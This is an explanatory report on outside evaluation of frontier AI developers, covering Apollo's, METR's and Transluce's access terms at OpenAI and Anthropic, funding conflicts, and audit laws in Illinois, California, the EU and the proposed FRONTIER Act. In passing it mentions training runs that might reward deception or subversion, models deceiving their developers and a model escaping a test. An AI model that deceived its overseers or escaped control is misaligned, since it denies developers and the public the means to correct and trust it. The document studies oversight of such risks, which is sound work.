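Apollo can examine training code, data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but it has agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these restrictions limited its work.

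Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and publish what it found. Without access to the logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment, but not what the engineer had said.

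There is a good case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as a finding. Reporting OpenAI's refusals also makes it harder for the company to refuse repeatedly without attracting attention. But the rule gives OpenAI control over facts that only its employees know. Requiring a second employee to confirm the account would also guard against mistakes, without letting the company judge evidence against itself.

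OpenAI also approves the employees Apollo can have substantive conversations with. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. An employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation, particularly after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

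OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but a less persuasive one of Altman's promise, which did not mention a pilot or a list of approved colleagues.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

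| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; publication needs attestation or independent confirmation | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
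| Developer's control over the report | Redactions in categories agreed in advance | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose | That it disputes a redaction | How restrictions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Apollo generally charges market rates | None, but free computing |

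METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. OpenAI decides much of what Apollo and Transluce can investigate, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out, but the headline goes too far because both groups can reach their own conclusions and publish criticism. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting embedded evaluators.

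### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, responded that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen added that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

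Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can provide extensive material about one training run and still leave out most of what an evaluator needs to judge its training in general.

The claim that training did not reward subversion is false if even one relevant run rewarded it, so an evaluator cannot confirm the claim by examining a single run. Suppose three of a developer's 20 training runs rewarded deception. An evaluator who examined one run at random would miss the problem 85% of the time, and would need to examine 12 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three.

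OpenAI's choice of run is still sensible. Apollo found in earlier work with the company that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for. The largest reinforcement learning run is therefore a likely place to find problems, and OpenAI does not seem to have picked a flattering example. If Apollo finds nothing there, that will be reassuring about that run but much weaker evidence about the others.

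Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if Apollo explained which evidence was missing. But people may remember only that outsiders spent four months at OpenAI and found no subversion.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which organisations to admit, and OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. OpenAI can screen these employees for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is normal for people who will see trade secrets. The companies' control over which organisations get access is the larger problem for independence. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

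Anthropic says its evaluators must not depend on it financially, but it pays directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government funds. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to an AFP story carried by The Standard.

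Accenture has many other clients, so it may survive a quarrel with Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator would. But Faculty's managers would be reluctant to lose such a large contract, and Accenture presumably expects a return on its own investment. The arrangement needs strong publication rights to offset these incentives, but Anthropic has so far given its newer partners weaker rights than it gave METR.

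METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use large amounts of free computing from developers, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This costs a developer little and saves METR a lot of money. METR could pay for the models it uses in other work, but it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased ones.

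David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Other critics point out that METR and Anthropic both have links to the same AI safety movement. METR's funding rules don't resolve this criticism, because people can share friends and beliefs without exchanging money. METR did contradict Anthropic's public account of its progress in November, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to do. Sacks could reply that an alarming conclusion suited a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

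OpenAI could also make the opposite complaint about METR. METR's staff include Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had exchanged messages with some of the dismissed researchers. These connections do not show that METR is biased, but readers of its work on OpenAI should know about them. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

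Apollo believes evaluators should generally charge developers a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on its evaluation. Since publishing these norms, Apollo has become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It also offers Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. A developer that Apollo evaluates could therefore also be a customer for its software, though this has evidently not stopped Meinke from criticising OpenAI.

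Goodfire's commercial position is more awkward. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company is not an ideal auditor of a host that recently tried to buy it.

In September, AI researchers published an open letter that called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and proposed minimum conditions. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 had signed by mid-October. The letter calls for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. It also says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

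METR comes closest to meeting the financial conditions. Apollo's fees are compatible with them, but large sales of Watcher to a developer it evaluates might not be. Whether Accenture meets them depends on what other business it does with Anthropic, which matters more for a large consulting company than for a research non-profit.

The rule against contingent payment is necessary but weak, because Anthropic or OpenAI could pay in full for a critical report and then choose a different evaluator for the next assessment.

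## Laws, standards and proposals for separating analyst from developer

Anthropic and OpenAI use outside evaluators voluntarily, but legislators in several American states and in Congress want to require outside checks, or at least to decide who is qualified to carry them out. The EU has included outside evaluation in a code of practice. Most of these rules let the developer choose its own auditor. They mainly cover whether a company follows its safety procedures, and only occasionally whether its published statistics are correct.

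### Illinois's annual audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York already required large developers to publish a safety framework describing their procedures for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Illinois was the first state to also require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year.

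Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the findings, and neither the audit organisation nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not expressly stop an individual auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

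The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can forbid notes and copies. An auditor can check a policy document under those limits, but recomputing a rate from 60,000 test records would be much harder unless the developer also let the auditor run its own software on the company's computers.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but state officials are also entitled only to the redacted version, so they can't easily tell whether a justification is honest.

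The audit does cover some published statistics. It applies to a whole section of the law, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines much as California's SB 53 does. An auditor could therefore object to a misleading test result on bioweapons. But the ban exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer in the earlier hypothetical test that published 1.75% when 3.2% and 8.0% were also defensible would probably be exempt. The ban also doesn't apply to risks short of a catastrophe, so an auditor would have no duty to check a figure like OpenAI's 0.07% of users in crisis.

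### Europe's code and California's registers

The EU's AI Act does not require outside audits of general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators.

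Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with bioweapons or a loss of human control. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The company picks the evaluators, explains its choice to the Commission's AI Office, and must give them adequate access, information and time. "Adequate" is open to interpretation, but the code also expects evaluators to control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality, which is better than anything in the Illinois law. The code does not require an audit of the company's own figures, though readers may be able to compare them with the evaluators' measurements.

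California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors whose expertise and independence the state has recognised. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, regardless of the result. It must report its methods and funding to the state each year, but not its findings. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers have one reason to take part, because a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

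The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. It bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit and stopped people from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law includes neither rule.

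The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The warning is fair, since customers may trust a state registration number more than they should. But a state that requires audits before it can vet auditors has to accept whoever offers, and Illinois has taken that risk. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for later requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

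### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require large developers to hire an auditor every year on much the same terms as in Illinois, but the audit would be narrower, covering only whether the company follows its own framework. The bill would also forbid developers to knowingly misstate their risk assessments in the report they publish with each new model, but it wouldn't require the auditor to check those reports.

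The biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, and could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which cannot be determined from statistics alone.

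The developer would still choose its IVO, but the IVO would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time. If a redaction in the public version looked too broad, officials could ask an under secretary of commerce to read the hidden passage and rule on the redaction. The under secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce a finding, much as engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had already reported the fault. This risk would give it a reason to be strict with a paying client. These provisions would require a capable regulator, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the bill on that point.

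LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by the middle of that month, but none had reached the House floor. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on third-party audits, which could stop other states from copying Illinois. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, but it still had no text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

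Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a later bill may look more like Trahan's outline.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code | FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs | California SB 813 |
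|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, audits from 2028 | Voluntary code | Bill | Law, audits optional |
| Who picks the analyst | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Left to the parties | Presumably the developer | Developer may pay |
| Access to records | What is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | "Adequate" access and information | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Whatever the developer agrees to |
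| Who controls publication | Developer, with redactions | Evaluator, within confidentiality | Developer, but government can review redactions | No duty to publish |
| Published statistics | Only misleading ones about catastrophic risk | Not audited, but evaluators run their own tests | No general check | No general check |

### Standards for evaluators and levels of assurance

AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, the evaluator should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to study its internal workings. The evaluator should also have enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and should control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the findings. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective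 Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the standard also excludes anyone who holds shares in the developer or whose immediate family does.

Readers can use AEF-1 to judge a particular arrangement. Apollo, for instance, might struggle to meet the condition on scope because it can examine only the models and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. But AEF-1 gives evaluators no power to make developers meet its conditions. Adan and colleagues object that the standard assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing.

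*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes audits of the whole company. Auditors would verify a developer's safety claims as well as its compliance with rules. Because the risks covered include addiction to AI and self-harm, the audits would apply to OpenAI's figures on users in distress, which would not be covered in Illinois. Many of Brundage's coauthors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business if audits became compulsory.

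The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the organisation. A level 4 auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They concede that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, even a good audit assumes the company's records are honest, as METR had to when Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

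These proposals borrow heavily from the rules for financial auditors, which Congress tightened in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. American auditors may not own shares in a company they audit or sell it certain other services, and the lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so managers can't simply dismiss one they dislike. A non-profit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work.

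Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms, make auditors disclose their financial ties, and require a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Under that rule, Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour in its models, could not also audit OpenAI.

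### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a public chatbot without the developer's permission, but they may lose their account or receive a legal threat. Adan and colleagues cite calls for a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules will face neither. Brundage and colleagues support targeted versions that would make the protection conditional on good practice and try to avoid leaving nobody liable for real harm. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against external evaluators who test models and publish their findings responsibly.

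The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed IVOs, making them immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. It would not help an uninvited researcher whose account a company had closed, as Facebook did to the New York University team in 2021.

Researchers with a safe harbour could choose the question, raise their own money and publish what they liked. They would have more freedom than almost any embedded evaluator, but no raw data. They could discover that a chatbot mishandles conversations about suicide, as Common Sense Media did with its test accounts, but not how many users have such conversations. A safe harbour costs little and needs no new institution, so there is little reason to wait for the audit laws before adopting one. The main difficulty is that attackers may pose as researchers. Requiring testers to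 report a flaw privately before publishing it would reduce this risk, but would delay publication somewhat.

### Who should pay

Each way of paying for outside analysis has a different weakness.

| Source of money | Existing example | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays its own auditor | Financial audits | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Compulsory pooled levy | Fees that drug companies pay for US reviews of their products | It needs a law and a trustworthy body to assign the work |
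| Trust funded by a company | Meta's Oversight Board | The company can decline to refill it |
| Industry and government together | Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | Two funders may both have a stake in the result |
| Government alone | Government AI institutes | Politicians can cut the budget or change the priorities |
| Philanthropy | METR | Donors may lose interest or have strong views of their own |

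Kalkar and colleagues favour the levy. Companies would pay in advance on a sliding scale, and a fund administrator would choose an IVO from competing bids. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick the replacement. The administrator would pay as the work reached agreed stages and would never see the findings. Part of the money would be reserved for replication, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a budget for re-analysis. The Gujarat trial supports the general idea, although it tested pooled payment only alongside other changes.

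One proposed model for such a fund is the PCAOB. It fits only partly, because its levy pays for inspecting auditors, while companies still pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees are a closer parallel, since the regulator that receives them also reviews the companies' drugs. But a regulator that depends on an industry's fees may become too attached to that industry.

Donations avoid these ties. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as money that the evaluator controls while it lasts, but they say the evaluator only partly controls free computing from a developer, because the developer can take it away. METR relies on both donations and free computing from developers.

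### Objections and replies

Kalkar and colleagues accept that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and that this group overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. Strict rules on shareholdings and past employment would leave even fewer eligible evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest professional certificates and a test used in forensic science, in which examiners receive simulated cases without being told which cases are simulated. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of its work to specialists.

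The shortage of auditors is less serious for statistics than for other parts of an audit. Judging whether a model might deceive its developers takes rare expertise, but many statisticians could check a denominator or recompute a rate. Marco Benedetti corrected Tesla's comparison without expertise in building self-driving cars. Auditors who check only published numbers could come from medicine, insurance or official statistics, where fewer people have friends at OpenAI or Anthropic.

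Checking a published number also exposes fewer trade secrets. An analyst who recalculates a refusal rate needs the prompts, answers and grades, but not the model's architecture. For more sensitive material, Kalkar and colleagues propose secure rooms with limits on copying, and revoking the status of any IVO that leaks. A company that thought a request went too far could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide. The EU already lets social media platforms propose other data when researchers ask for access. Chatbot conversations raise a harder problem because they contain users' secrets.

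The cost of the work looks manageable. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. If each person costs $600,000 a year, a generous assumption, that is about $320,000, or 0.06% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers, which has revenue of $500 million. A full audit might cost ten times as much, or about 0.6%.

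Delay may be a bigger burden than expense. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so three could appear between six-monthly IVO reports. Checking every model before release would slow the company down, but a check every six months might cover a model that few people still used. To narrow the gap, the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO seven days to report after determining that an earlier approval is no longer valid. Automatically recalculating a few headline statistics could keep up with new releases more easily than a full assessment.

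The history of credit rating agencies suggests how repeat business can corrupt an auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold securities paid these agencies to rate them. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the findings would not have prevented this, because banks rewarded lenient agencies with further contracts. Having a fund assign the work would remove most of that reward. The threat of losing a licence, as in the FRONTIER Act, would offset some of the reward, but only if the regulator discovered the leniency.

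Lenient audits would also make false assurance worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a serious flaw, and that auditors find 60% of these flaws and never raise a false alarm. They catch 12 developers and pass 88, of which eight, or 9%, are flawed. If auditors are lenient with regular clients and find only 30% of the flaws, they pass 94 developers, of which 14, or 15%, are flawed. Passing the lenient audit therefore lowers the chance that a developer has a serious flaw only from 20% to 15%, but many people would still take a clean report as proof of safety.

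Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. California's agency will have to state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. These precautions are sensible, but advertisers are unlikely to mention them. An auditor could prevent more misunderstanding by publishing its own calculation next to the company's, with the range of results that other defensible choices would give.

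### Statistics computed by government

A government body could do the measuring itself, so that no one would need to choose an auditor. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. According to Vedomosti, the legislation Obernolte hopes to pass would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have independent verification organizations (IVOs) do the evaluating, and think it may be wise to protect even the body that oversees IVOs from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

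Two American measures, the federal FRONTIER Act and one in Illinois, would have officials compile a safety statistic. Developers would report each critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the government would publish or pass on anonymised totals every year. The first totals would be due by January 2028 under the federal bill and by January 2029 in Illinois. The company would still decide first whether an event qualified. The federal bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model, while Illinois counts only a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in a dangerous way. A model's escape from a test that involved no injury or deception could therefore appear in the federal total but not the Illinois one.

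Neither measure requires incident reports to include how much people used the model. If incidents rose from 10 to 15 while use doubled, the rate per task would fall by a quarter, but officials would see only the increase in incidents. NHTSA's crash database also lacks data on use.
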